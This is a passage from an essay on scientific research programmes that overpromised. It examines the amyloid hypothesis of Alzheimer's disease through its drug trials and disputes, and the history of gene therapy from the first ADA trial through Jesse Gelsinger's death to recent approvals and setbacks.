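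Dawid says that many string theorists now think they were too confident about completing the theory, and that in public they usually defend the theory as worth pursuing. They have corrected their claims, although no group of them seems to have announced the correction the way MIRI or Redwood did.

Vafa remains much more hopeful. He told Gizmodo in November 2025 that a model he had helped propose in 2019 was the best fit to new measurements suggesting that dark energy is weakening, and that physicists should have a clearer picture within five to ten years. Unlike most of the earlier promises, this one has a date, but he calls the model "string-motivated", so if the measurements go against it, string theorists could drop it without giving up string theory.

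## The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease

The leading idea about Alzheimer's disease is that a protein fragment called amyloid beta causes it. Unlike string theory, which has never had a decisive experiment, this idea has been tested in dozens of clinical trials, but researchers still disagree about whether it is right. Drugs based on it failed for about twenty years. Since 2022, two of them have slowed the disease slightly, and researchers now argue about what that means.

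### What Hardy and Higgins proposed

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer examined the brain of a woman who had died with dementia and found two kinds of deposit. Plaques, made mainly of the protein amyloid beta, lie between the brain cells, and tangles of another protein, tau, form inside them. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins argued that the plaques come first. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline* quotes their claim that amyloid deposits are "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology" and that the tangles, dying cells, damaged blood vessels and dementia follow directly from them.

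Two enzymes produce amyloid beta by cutting a larger protein called APP. Beta-secretase cuts APP in one place, gamma-secretase cuts it further along, and the piece between the cuts is amyloid beta. So the obvious things for drug companies to try were blocking either enzyme, stopping the fragments from clumping together, or clearing away the clumps.

The best evidence was genetic. In 1991 Hardy's group found a mutation in the APP gene in a family whose members developed Alzheimer's in middle age. Mutations in two other genes, which both code for part of gamma-secretase, have the same effect. People with Down syndrome have a third copy of the APP gene, and *Amyloid β-based therapy for Alzheimer's disease* describes how the extra copy leads to more amyloid beta, then plaques, then cognitive decline. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare APP mutation that reduces amyloid production and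 protects people from the disease. These findings are hard to explain unless amyloid helps cause at least some cases of Alzheimer's.

But these inherited forms make up less than 5% of cases, as Behl (2024) points out in *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis*. Researchers could apply the genetic findings to other patients only because the neurologist Robert Katzman had persuaded them in 1976 to treat the rare early disease and the common dementia of old age as one illness. According to Behl, 30–40% of old people with normal cognition also have amyloid deposits in their brains.

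Hardy promoted the idea from the start. *The rare and the common* recounts that he and David Allsop offered it in 1991 as a basis for designing drugs, and that they tried to commercialise the discovery of the mutation. Hardy later described the 1992 paper as short and clear enough that "even a venture capitalist or a corporate CEO can read to the end". In 2006 he wrote that the paper had taken perhaps a week to write, and that he had meant it as a framework for a research agenda, not as a definitive statement. In Laudan's terms, he was asking people to pursue the idea, but many went further and accepted it.

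### The early failures

In 1999 researchers reported that vaccinating mice with amyloid beta prevented plaques. The makers of AN1792, the first such vaccine for humans, stopped a mid-sized trial because 6% of patients developed inflammation of the brain and its lining. Autopsies of a few participants later suggested that the vaccine had cleared plaques but not tangles.

Six more drugs then completed phase 3 trials, the large trials companies run before seeking approval, and all six missed their main goals. Karran and Hardy (2014) reviewed each drug in *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, which was unusually frank given that Hardy was one of the hypothesis's originators. They thought several had been very unlikely to work. Tarenflurbil, for example, reached the brains of mice at about a 250th of the concentration that had worked in cells, and its makers still tested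 it on 1,684 patients.

Semagacestat did block its target, gamma-secretase, but the enzyme also cuts other proteins the body needs. Patients on the highest dose got worse at everyday activities, skin cancer became more common, and the company stopped the trials.

Bapineuzumab was an antibody designed to help immune cells clear plaques. It missed its goals in a trial of 234 patients, but appeared to help in an exploratory analysis of those who had received all six infusions. That is weak evidence, because people who complete treatment may differ from those who drop out. Its developers went ahead with four trials involving about 4,500 patients in total, and cancelled the other two after two failed. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (2026) argues that when mid-stage results are ambiguous, institutional pressure can determine whether a drug advances,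 since a company that has already spent heavily finds it easier to continue than to stop.

Solanezumab, another antibody, captured single molecules of amyloid beta in the blood, which was supposed to draw more of it out of the brain. It failed in two trials with about 2,000 patients, although those with mild disease seemed to decline cognitively a little more slowly. Its maker, Eli Lilly, then ran a third trial in more than 2,000 people with mild disease, and that failed too, in 2016.

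Between 2017 and 2019, several companies abandoned experimental drugs that block beta-secretase, some of which had made patients' thinking slightly worse. In March 2019 Biogen also stopped two trials of its antibody aducanumab after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Karlawish (2019), in *Aducanumab*, recalls that the year swung from "crushing despair to giddy optimism", because seven months later Biogen announced that the drug might work after all.

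### Three antibodies that clear plaques

Aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab all remove large amounts of plaque. The table compares them on the CDR-SB, a scale on which a clinician rates memory, judgement and daily life from 0 (healthy) to 18 (severe dementia). The trials lasted about 18 months and used slightly different methods to count small bleeds.

| | Aducanumab (high dose) | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
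|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,638 and 1,647, in two trials | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Difference from placebo, in points | 0.39 better in one trial, 0.03 worse in the other | 0.45 better | 0.70 better |
| Relative change in decline | 22% slower and 2% faster | 27% slower | 29% slower |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 35% and 3% | 13% and 2% | 24% and 2% |
| Small bleeds on scans, drug and placebo | 19% and 7% | 17% and 9% | 31% and 14% |
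| US regulator | Accelerated approval, June 2021 | Accelerated approval, January 2023; full approval, July 2023 | Full approval, July 2024 |
| European regulator | Advised against it, 2021 | Advised against it, then reversed, 2024 | Advised against it, then reversed, 2025 |

The effect of lecanemab can sound large or small depending on how it is reported. Over 18 months, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale, and patients on the drug worsened by 1.21. The decline was 27% smaller on the drug, but the difference was only 2.5% of the full scale. If people decline at a steady rate, those on placebo would have worsened by 1.21 points after about 13 months, so the drug delayed the decline by roughly five months.

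The main measure in donanemab's trial was a different scale, the iADRS, which Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, says covers thinking as well as activities such as driving and managing money. On that scale, donanemab slowed decline by 22% overall and by 35% in patients with less tau in their brains.

Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, then analysed more data and found that one showed a benefit at the high dose and the other, which had the same design, did not. Biogen said this was because fewer patients in the failed trial had received enough full doses. The US Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers voted against the drug. The agency approved it anyway, because it judged that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients, and required Biogen to run another trial. In 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the new trial, so nobody has tested its explanation for the conflicting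 results.

Newer results for the other two drugs are encouraging but less rigorous. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Extended Phase III Trial of Alzheimer's Drug Showed Growing Benefit* reports that donanemab's advantage grew from 0.6 points at 18 months to 1.2 points at 36 months of follow-up. However, the comparison group was untreated people from a separate study, who may have differed from the trial's patients in ways that matching does not remove. The safety evidence is better because it comes from a randomised trial, with 843 participants. A slower start to treatment reduced the rate of brain swelling to 14%, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Eli Lilly announces positive results from TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 6 Phase IIIb study*.

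### Did the explanations predict anything?

Two long-standing critics, Rudy Castellani and George Perry, have called amyloid a "Teflon hypothesis" because no failure seems to stick to it. Hardy (2023), in *Anti-amyloid therapies work for Alzheimer's disease*, replied that he made no apology for changing his mind over thirty years and would have been wasting his time if he had not. Lakatos would have agreed, provided each change led to a prediction that could fail. Defenders of the hypothesis have offered three main explanations for the failed trials, and these explanations did lead to predictions, with mixed results.

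One explanation for the failure of amyloid drugs in trials is that the patients were too ill. If amyloid starts the disease and other processes then keep it going, treatment should work better early on. Lilly tested this with solanezumab, first in people with mild disease and then in 1,169 people who had amyloid but no symptoms. Both trials failed. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that solanezumab does not clear plaques, so it could not have helped at any stage.

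Donanemab does clear amyloid plaques, and it slowed decline by a larger percentage in patients with less tau, who are usually at an earlier stage. The absolute benefit hardly differed, at 3.25 points on the 144-point iADRS for these patients and 2.92 points for everyone in the trial. The percentage was higher mainly because people with less tau decline more slowly even without the drug.

A better test is TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, in which Lilly is giving donanemab to people who have plaques but no symptoms. The trial was still running in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

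**The drugs removed too little amyloid.** This explanation has held up best. In 2014, Karran and Hardy wrote that nobody had yet tested whether clearing plaques helps patients, because bapineuzumab's side effects had kept the doses low. Alzforum's *2019—A Year of Hope for Alzheimer's Research* described the hope that clearing plaques would "maybe—just maybe" help if patients got enough of a drug early enough. In large trials reported after that, lecanemab and donanemab slowed patients' decline. Gantenerumab, which removed less plaque than its makers had expected, failed in 2022.

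Hardy now says that successful therapies remove amyloid and unsuccessful ones do not. That is nearly right, but aducanumab removed a lot of amyloid in both of its trials and helped patients in only one. The small size of the benefit is also a problem. After 76 weeks, about three-quarters of the people on donanemab had so little plaque left that a scan would look normal, but the treated group as a whole was still getting worse.

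The drugs may have attacked the wrong form of amyloid. Many researchers came to suspect that small soluble clusters of amyloid, called oligomers, do more harm than the plaques. Hardy and his fellow advocate Dennis Selkoe conceded in 2002 that nobody had identified the toxic form in living brains. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Morris, Clark and Vissel, 2014) still listed the nature, presence and role of oligomers among the unresolved questions.

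If oligomers cause the damage, drugs that target them should work better than drugs that target only plaques. Crenezumab binds strongly to oligomers but failed. Lecanemab prefers large soluble clusters and donanemab binds only to plaques, yet they help patients about equally. The oligomer idea could still be true, because clearing plaques may also reduce the soluble forms, but the trials have provided no separate evidence for it.

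### The dispute over the 2026 Cochrane review

In April 2026 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*. Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026) combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. They called the effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial" and advised researchers to turn to other mechanisms.

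The average effect on dementia severity was 0.12 standard deviations. A randomly chosen treated patient would have done better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the drugs had no effect. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, according to Cochrane's plain-language summary. The drugs did not increase deaths or other serious harms.

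The review drew an immediate response. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. In statements that Andrews collected in *UK Dementia Research Institute responds to Cochrane review*, the neuroscientist Bart De Strooper said that the review "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". For example, if two drugs slow decline by 0.45 points, seven do nothing and all nine trials are the same size, the average effect is 0.1 points, which is not the effect of any of the drugs.

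De Strooper is right that a patient considering lecanemab should look at the results for lecanemab. The reviewers also went too far in concluding that removing amyloid does not help, because many of the trials they averaged tested drugs that removed little of it. *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (Snyder, Tampi and colleagues, 2026) makes both points.

But separating out the successful drugs only raises the benefit from trivial to small. In comments reported by IFLScience, Robert Howard of University College London put it at around 2% of the range of the scales and said that some commentators had raised false hopes. The true benefit could be even smaller, because brain swelling can reveal to patients and doctors who is getting the drug, and that knowledge may affect how they rate symptoms.

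People on both sides of this argument have interests. Hardy has consulted for the companies that sell lecanemab and donanemab, and De Strooper has advised them. Of the six scientists whose statements Andrews collected, Paul Morgan of Cardiff University was the most receptive to the review, and he declared no conflicts. The drug companies paid for all 17 trials. Part of the review's funding came from the drug-governance office of an Italian region, which may have to decide whether to pay for these drugs. Medical Brief reported that Britain's NHS does not cover them, although its advisory body was re-examining the evidence in April 2026 after the manufacturers won appeals.

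### Did the field shut out other ideas?

In 2019 the science journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical publication STAT that the most influential Alzheimer's researchers had "systematically thwarted alternative approaches". She had interviewed more than two dozen scientists who worked outside the amyloid hypothesis. They said that journals had rejected their papers, grant panels had marked them down and conferences had not let them speak. The Free Press has since taken up Begley's charge.

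Ruth Itzhaki, who had found herpes virus in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, applied unsuccessfully in 2004 for a fellowship meant for research that challenges orthodoxy. One reviewer gave her top marks, but another gave her 3 out of 10 on key criteria and a third called the role of infections a fringe topic. Rachael Neve was an established researcher in the field who had helped to discover how APP mutations cause the disease. She said that an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" if she wanted any more grants.

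The funding figures are unreliable. Raymond Tesi, who runs a company developing an anti-inflammatory drug, estimated that 90% of all public, charitable and commercial spending in 2015 was based on the assumption that removing amyloid was the way to treat Alzheimer's. The figure is a guess, and he had struggled to raise money for a rival approach. APM Reports (2019) also concluded that research money had gone to one theory and left alternatives unexamined. The NIH did fund some work on inflammation, tau and other ideas, though Begley described it as tiny islands in a sea of amyloid grants.

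Paul Aisen, who has led many amyloid trials, rejected the charge. He said that researchers were responsible for choosing the most promising studies, and that he did not think a more open field would have made more progress. He and Selkoe blamed a shortage of money. The NIH spent only $425 million on Alzheimer's in 2012, compared with $2.4 billion in 2019, and reviewers with little money to award tend to fund the leading hypothesis. Selkoe denied that anyone had deliberately blocked other approaches, but he also told Begley, against his own interest, that he had no doubt broader research would have put the field further ahead.

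Begley's interviews show that many able scientists felt shut out, but not how often reviewers turned down good proposals because of the theory behind them, since most grant applications fail in any field. Studies of what happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies offer a more systematic test.

Begley described three treatments in development that were based on neglected ideas: an antiviral drug, Tesi's anti-inflammatory, and bryostatin, a compound that protects the connections between brain cells. All three have since missed their main goals in trials, so the rejected grant applications probably did not contain the missing cure. But each of these ideas had only one or two modest trials, whereas amyloid researchers had dozens of attempts to find the right antibody and dose. Such uneven testing makes it hard to learn which theory was better.

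The two camps are less separate than they were. Malú Tansey told Begley that when she gave her first talk as a junior professor, in 2002, a senior colleague stood up and said inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. In 2026 she signed the reply to Cochrane alongside Hardy, Selkoe and Aisen.

### The retracted 2006 paper

Over-promotion leaves the data intact, so sceptics can still draw a different conclusion from it, but manipulated data can mislead them as well. The amyloid field has also had a prominent case of data manipulation.

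In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in Nature that they had found an oligomer, Aβ*56, in the brains of mice with memory problems. When they injected it into healthy young rats, the rats' memories got worse. Other researchers cited the paper more than 2,000 times. In December 2021 a whistleblower contacted the journalist Charles Piller, who describes the tip in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*. The following year Piller published an investigation of apparently doctored images in Science. Nature retracted the paper in June 2024. Ashe accepted that somebody had manipulated the images, though she still believed the conclusions. Lesné was the only author who did not agree to the retraction.

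Science Friday introduced an excerpt from Piller's book by saying that research supporting the amyloid hypothesis "was fraudulent", which is far too broad. The hypothesis was 14 years old when the paper appeared, and the evidence from family mutations and Down syndrome does not depend on the paper. Bapineuzumab, solanezumab and lecanemab came from other lines of work, and none of the drugs in the large trials was designed to target Aβ*56. The paper did support the idea that oligomers are the toxic form. It appeared when that idea was becoming a popular way to explain why plaques match symptoms so poorly, and it may have drawn money and researchers towards a molecule that other laboratories struggled to find.

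### What the drugs vindicate

If unblinding does not account for the benefit, the trials of lecanemab and donanemab show that amyloid does some harm in people who already have symptoms. Critics who thought plaques were only a remnant of cell death would then have to explain why removing them helps. Hardy wrote in 2023 that amyloid had clearly been a legitimate and successful target, which is now easy to defend as a claim about what was worth pursuing.

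The stronger 1992 hypothesis was that dementia follows directly from the deposits, which implies that people should stop getting worse once the deposits are gone. Hardy no longer expects this. He said in 2022 that he and the field had once had the idea of a "magic bullet" but no longer thought that. In their 2014 paper, he and Karran had already set out three possibilities: amyloid might drive the disease throughout, it might have to stay above some threshold to do so, or it might trigger a process that then continues without it. A trigger would explain why clearing plaques late helps so little, but the drug results do not show what the later process is.

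Tau is one candidate. In November 2026 researchers presented results for diranersen, which reduces the amount of tau that cells make. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that patients on the most effective dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks, a difference of 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. That difference is more than double lecanemab's, but it was measured over a longer period and in a mid-stage trial, and such trials have misled this field before. Even if a larger trial confirms the result, both camps could claim it, since tau is both a rival target to amyloid and the next step in Hardy's cascade.

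Karran and Hardy wrote that the amyloid hypothesis, as they understood it, would be invalid if a drug prevented or greatly delayed amyloid deposits and people developed dementia at the same rate anyway. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 does not quite test this, because its participants already have plaques. But if donanemab clears those plaques years before any symptoms and participants still develop dementia at the same rate, the only one of the old explanations left will be that treatment should have started even sooner.

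## Gene therapy: oversold, halted and rebuilt

Alzheimer's researchers still disagree about whether amyloid is the right target. Gene therapists had a clearer target, because many inherited diseases come from a single faulty gene and the obvious remedy is a working copy. That idea turned out to be right, but its advocates promised cures before anybody had a safe way to get genes into enough cells. The first approval by a Western regulator came more than twenty years after the first trial.

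### How a virus carries a gene

A virus is a small set of genes in a protein shell, and it reproduces by getting those genes into cells. To turn one into a vector, or carrier, researchers remove some or all of its genes so that it cannot multiply, and splice in the human gene they want to deliver. The vector enters a cell as the virus would, and the cell uses the new gene to make the missing protein. Doctors can inject the vector into the body, or take cells out, treat them in a dish and put them back.

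| Vector | What happens to the new gene | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Early retroviruses | Joins the chromosomes at an unpredictable place and passes to the cell's descendants | Works only in dividing cells, and can switch on a cancer gene nearby |
| Adenovirus | Stays outside the chromosomes and soon stops working | Provokes a strong immune reaction |
| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) | Mostly stays outside the chromosomes, but can work for years in cells that rarely divide | Has room only for small genes, and can be toxic at high doses |
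| Lentivirus, adapted from HIV | Joins the chromosomes, even in cells that are not dividing | Still carries some risk of cancer |

All of this is much easier in a dish than in a person, where the vector has to reach the right cells in large numbers and survive the immune system. Inder Verma of the Salk Institute said gene therapy had only three problems, "delivery, delivery and delivery", according to Time's *Fixing the Genes*.

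### The first trial

In September 1990 French Anderson, Michael Blaese and Kenneth Culver of the NIH began treating a four-year-old girl with ADA deficiency. Children with this disease lack an enzyme, so a poison builds up and kills the T cells that direct the immune system. The team took T cells from her blood, added the ADA gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells about 12 days later. A nine-year-old girl joined the trial in January 1991, and each girl had 11 or 12 infusions over about two years.

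Bone marrow stem cells would have been a better target, because they produce new blood cells for life. Anderson's rival Richard Mulligan had argued in 1987 that a gene added to mature cells would disappear when those cells died, as the Los Angeles Times' *More Labs Than Patients* recounts. The NIH team used T cells because it had gotten only weak, short-lived gene activity from monkey stem cells.

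The younger girl's T-cell count rose to normal within six months and stayed there. Her cells eventually made nearly half as much ADA as her parents' did. The older girl's count rose quickly too. But only about 1% of her T cells carried the new gene and her ADA level hardly changed, so something other than the gene had probably helped her.

The most likely candidate was PEG-ADA, an injected form of the missing enzyme, which both girls took throughout. The doctors could not ethically withdraw a life-saving drug to test an unproven one, but they halved the dose and both girls stayed well. Patients treated with the enzyme alone usually get worse when their dose is reduced. Blaese said that as a scientist he wanted to know what would happen if the girls stopped taking PEG-ADA, but as their paediatrician he was not ready to find out. *Results From First Human Gene Therapy Clinical Trial* (1995),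 the National Human Genome Research Institute press release that quotes him, nevertheless calls the results "remarkable in both girls".

Anderson made bolder claims in public. At a conference in June 1995 he said that his first patient was "doing beautifully" and that more than 600 people had enrolled in trials "without any reported or reportable side-effects", according to BioWorld (1995). By then regulators had stopped a cystic fibrosis trial because an adenovirus vector had caused severe inflammation. Anderson had also co-founded Genetic Therapy Inc. on the basis of a patent on his method, according to a BioWorld profile, and the company helped to pay for his laboratory.

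Early in 1999 he told Time that gene therapy would revolutionise medicine within twenty years and that "virtually every disease" would have gene therapy as one of its treatments. When asked about the evidence, he conceded in the same article that nobody had conclusive evidence of success in any human disease, but a reader would have remembered the forecast more than the concession.

### The Orkin–Motulsky report

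Harold Varmus, the virologist who ran the NIH, had begun to doubt that the agency was getting its money's worth from gene therapy. Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* quotes his concern that "we weren't fulfilling the promise of gene therapy in any obvious way". In 1995 he appointed a panel to advise him on the roughly $200 million a year the NIH was spending on the field. Two medical geneticists, Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, chaired it.

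That December, the panel wrote in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) that the NIH had approved 106 trials and 597 people had taken part in gene transfer experiments, but nobody had definitively shown that a treatment worked. Most of the trials could not have shown this because they were small and lacked suitable controls. Researchers often used tests that could detect a gene in very few cells, when they needed to measure how much protein the patient was making. Nobody had yet permanently cured a genetic disease by treating body cells, even in mice.

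The NIH panel also looked at the ADA trial. PEG-ADA made the results hard to interpret, and some of the first patients had rather mild symptoms before treatment. In another trial, five patients with dangerously high inherited cholesterol showed little or no change.

The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors, "be they academic, federal, or industrial", for the widespread belief that gene therapy already worked. "Federal" included the NIH, which had issued its release about the two girls seven weeks earlier. The panel worried most about patients. It said people with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs if they expected a cure soon, and couples at risk of having a child with a fatal disease might decide to take the chance. It also warned that companies could use premature trials and uncritical reports to attract investors.

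Its main recommendations were to:

- put more effort into vectors, and into how cells treat foreign genes
- hold gene therapy trials to the same standards as other clinical research
- make gene therapists compete with other scientists for grants, without special review committees or more dedicated centres
- be more restrained in public about results and prospects.

The panel did not ask anyone to stop testing gene therapy on people. It thought animals were a poor guide to some human reactions, citing the inflammation in cystic fibrosis patients. In Laudan's terms, the panel still thought the agenda worth pursuing but saw no reason yet to accept that gene therapy worked.

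Many people in the field agreed, at least in part. In *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, Brown reports that Alan Smith, a senior vice president at the biotechnology company Genzyme, accepted that hype did not help but said that a business had to get funded and that "hype wouldn't be unheard of". James Wilson, who directed the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, told Kreeger in *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype* that he expected an era "primarily focused on basic research".

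He was half right. By early 1999 Verma had built a vector from HIV, and Wilson was planning trials with AAV, which provoked less inflammation. But clinical testing also sped up. In mid-1995 Anderson counted about 130 trials and just over 600 patients worldwide. Less than four years later, Time reported some 300 trials and more than 3,000 patients. Companies were already spending more on gene therapy than the NIH was, and a report to the NIH's director could not bind them. In 1997 the NIH also gave up its power to approve or reject individual trials, leaving that to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

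### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

By 1999, Wilson's institute was supporting seven clinical trials, including one for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Boys with the severe form fall into a coma within days of birth. Wilson ran the trial with Steven Raper, a surgeon, and Mark Batshaw, who had helped develop the standard drug treatment. *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes how they designed the trial and what went wrong.

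The team considered treating newborns but worried that parents of a dying baby could not consent freely. It chose adults with mild or no symptoms, who could consent but had almost nothing to gain. In mice, the first version of the vector had corrected the disease for at most about a month.

The team planned to treat six groups of three people. Each group would get about three times the dose of the one before, so the last group would get roughly 300 times as much as the first. The vector was an adenovirus. At the highest dose, its first version had caused severe liver damage and clotting problems in monkeys, which died or had to be put down. For people, the team used a third version with more viral genes removed, and set the maximum dose at a seventeenth of the one that had harmed the monkeys.

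Wilson thought the lower dose and the new version of the virus together gave a safety margin of 100 to 1,000. The lower dose accounted for a factor of only 17, so the remaining factor of about 6 to 60 must have come from the belief that the new version was safer. The researchers now think the virus's protein shell set off the fatal reaction, and removing genes from inside the shell did not change the shell itself.

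Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, received the highest dose on 13 September 1999. A 19-year-old woman had already taken the same dose and recovered from fever and flu-like symptoms. Gelsinger's immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the infusion. He had more antibodies against the virus than the woman did, probably from an earlier infection. In 2020 Wilson and two colleagues published evidence that these antibodies had contributed to the reaction by binding to the vector. Penn Medicine's *James M. Wilson, MD, PhD* lists the paper among his publications.

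Nobody could have predicted exactly this reaction, but the team had withheld information that regulators and volunteers should have had:

- **New monkey results.** While the trial was under way, more monkeys died in a separate cancer project after high doses of the first two versions. Monkeys given the third version survived but had low platelet counts. The team discussed these results, decided they added nothing new and planned to put them in its next annual report to the FDA.
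- **The consent form.** It did not mention that any monkeys had died. The team also failed to update it properly with the side effects in earlier volunteers, though staff told people about encouraging results.
- **Gelsinger's eligibility.** His ammonia level hovered around the limit for joining the trial, which the team had already raised from 50 to 70 micromoles per litre. The doctors thought the fluctuation did not matter, but the protocol gave them no such discretion.

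Wilson had founded a gene therapy company, Genovo, which funded part of his laboratory. He and the university both owned stock in it, and the university's former medical dean held key patents on the technique, according to *Penn Settles Gene Therapy Suit*. The university had set up two committees to manage Wilson's conflict of interest, limited him to under 30% of non-voting stock and disclosed his interest on page 11 of the consent form. Genovo did not sponsor the trial, but a successful trial would probably have raised the company's value.

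That December, Wilson told an NIH committee that human error by his team had not caused the death (*Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1999). A year later the FDA accused him of failing to protect his subjects and of giving misleading statements to the university's ethics board (*FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000). Gelsinger's family sued and settled in 2000. In 2005 the university and Batshaw's hospital each paid the government a little over $500,000 to settle allegations of false statements and claims (University of Pennsylvania Almanac). That settlement barred Wilson from human clinical research until 2010, according to The Badger Herald. None of the parties admitted the allegations.

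### What Wilson later accepted

Wilson admitted much more in his 2009 article than he had in 1999. He wrote that several of the government's allegations "indeed had merit", called the failure to follow the rules inexcusable and accepted full responsibility. He also wrote that he should not have run the trial without enough staff to supervise it, and that his rule for worrying results was now "If you think about reporting – then do so!"

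He had at first thought the accusation of a financial conflict was unfounded. He later came to think it was legitimate, because nobody can show that a stake in the outcome had no effect on their decisions. He added that recognition from colleagues, which brings grants and promotion, also influences a scientist's decisions. And he thought that scientists who believe in a technology may find it hard to describe its limits fairly to a volunteer. The team had kept him away from the volunteers for that reason, but the consent form left out the monkeys' deaths.

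The article should carry somewhat less weight as an admission against interest, because Wilson wrote it nearly a decade after the death, once all the litigation was over, and disclosed in the acknowledgements that the idea for it came up during settlement talks with the government. He maintained that his team never meant to withhold information. Most of what he accepted concerns how the team ran the trial. He questioned the decision to use healthy adults, but did not ask whether adenovirus had been ready for use in human livers at all, though Orkin and Motulsky had warned about the reactions it caused four years before the death.

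### Leukaemia in the French trial

In 2000 Alain Fischer, Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and colleagues in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy in a genetic disease. They treated infants with X-linked SCID, another inherited failure of the immune system, by adding the missing gene to stem cells. In this disease, corrected cells survive and multiply much better than uncorrected ones, so even a small number could rebuild a child's immune system.

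Two years later one of the children developed leukaemia. Three more children in the Paris trial later developed it too, and one of the four died. A child in a similar trial in London also developed leukaemia. The retrovirus had inserted itself near a gene that promotes cell growth, and a strong genetic switch it carried had turned that gene on. The NIH panel had warned in 1995 that large, repeated doses of retroviruses could in theory cause leukaemia, although the French children had received only a single treatment.

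Unlike the OTC volunteers, these children had a fatal disease, and most of them were alive years later with working immune systems. The leukaemias therefore revealed a specific fault to fix rather than showing that the treatment was worthless, and many teams moved to lentiviruses without the strong switch.

### Better vectors, then approvals

Progress was clearest in ADA deficiency, the disease that Anderson and Blaese had started with. Doctors in Milan treated stem cells instead of T cells, and gave the children mild chemotherapy to make room for the cells in their marrow. They also didn't give the children the enzyme, so that any recovery would be much easier to credit to the gene. European regulators approved the treatment in 2016.

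A newer version uses a lentivirus. HealthDay's *Lentiviral Gene Therapy Shows Sustained Clinical Efficacy for ADA-SCID* reports on 62 patients in the United States and Britain whom researchers followed for a median of 7.5 years. All were alive, none had leukaemia, and 59 no longer needed the enzyme, which Blaese had not dared to withdraw from his two patients. But at least seven of 67 children treated with a lentivirus for a rare brain disease later developed blood cancers.

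AAV largely replaced adenovirus for treatments that go directly into the body. US regulators approved an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness in 2017 and another for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, in 2019. The second uses a type of AAV that Wilson's laboratory discovered after Gelsinger's death. 2019 was also the end of the twenty years in which Anderson had expected gene therapy to reach "virtually every disease". Doctors had a handful of gene therapies by then, mostly for rare diseases and blood cancers, which was a real achievement but far short of his prediction.

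Researchers have also returned to OTC deficiency. An AAV trial of 11 people helped some of them without serious safety problems, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *First patient treated with groundbreaking gene therapy trial* (2025) describes a 14-month-old boy, the first person in the world to receive another new treatment. Wilson's team had once decided not to treat babies with the disease, but a company that grew out of his programme has since won permission to test gene editing in them, as Endpoints News' *Jim Wilson startup gets FDA green light* reported.

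### New successes and new deaths

In May 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had designed a gene-editing treatment for one baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a disease closely related to OTC deficiency. They made it in about six months and delivered it in tiny fatty particles instead of a virus. KJ could soon eat more protein and take less medication, though one child's improvement isn't enough to tell how well the method will work for others.

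The same year, two teenage boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an approved AAV treatment. A man also died in a trial of a related treatment from the same company, Sarepta. Muscle makes up much of the body, so these treatments need very high doses. Wilson's laboratory had published a warning in 2018 after high doses of AAV seriously harmed monkeys and piglets, and he had resigned as an adviser to another company developing a Duchenne treatment because of such risks. This time he had followed his own rule about reporting, somewhat against his own interests, since much of his later career depended on AAV.

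In January 2026 the FDA paused two programmes at another company, Regenxbio, after doctors found a brain tumour in a child treated four years earlier. The agency then rejected the company's treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare childhood disease. *FDA rejects Regenxbio's rare disease gene therapy*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency objected to the comparison groups and the use of an indirect measure of benefit. The FDA also asked uniQure for a randomised trial of its Huntington's disease treatment, according to AgencyIQ's *uniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands*.

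Orkin and Motulsky had made similar complaints about controls and measurements thirty years earlier. But senators and patient groups objected that the FDA was changing its requirements late, and the agency reversed its position on both treatments, as BioSpace's *REGENXBIO to resubmit application for Hunter gene therapy* reports. Families of children with a rare, fatal disease have good reason to resist a trial in which some patients get no treatment. Without such a trial, though, doctors may have the same trouble Blaese had working out what helped.

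### What corrected the field?

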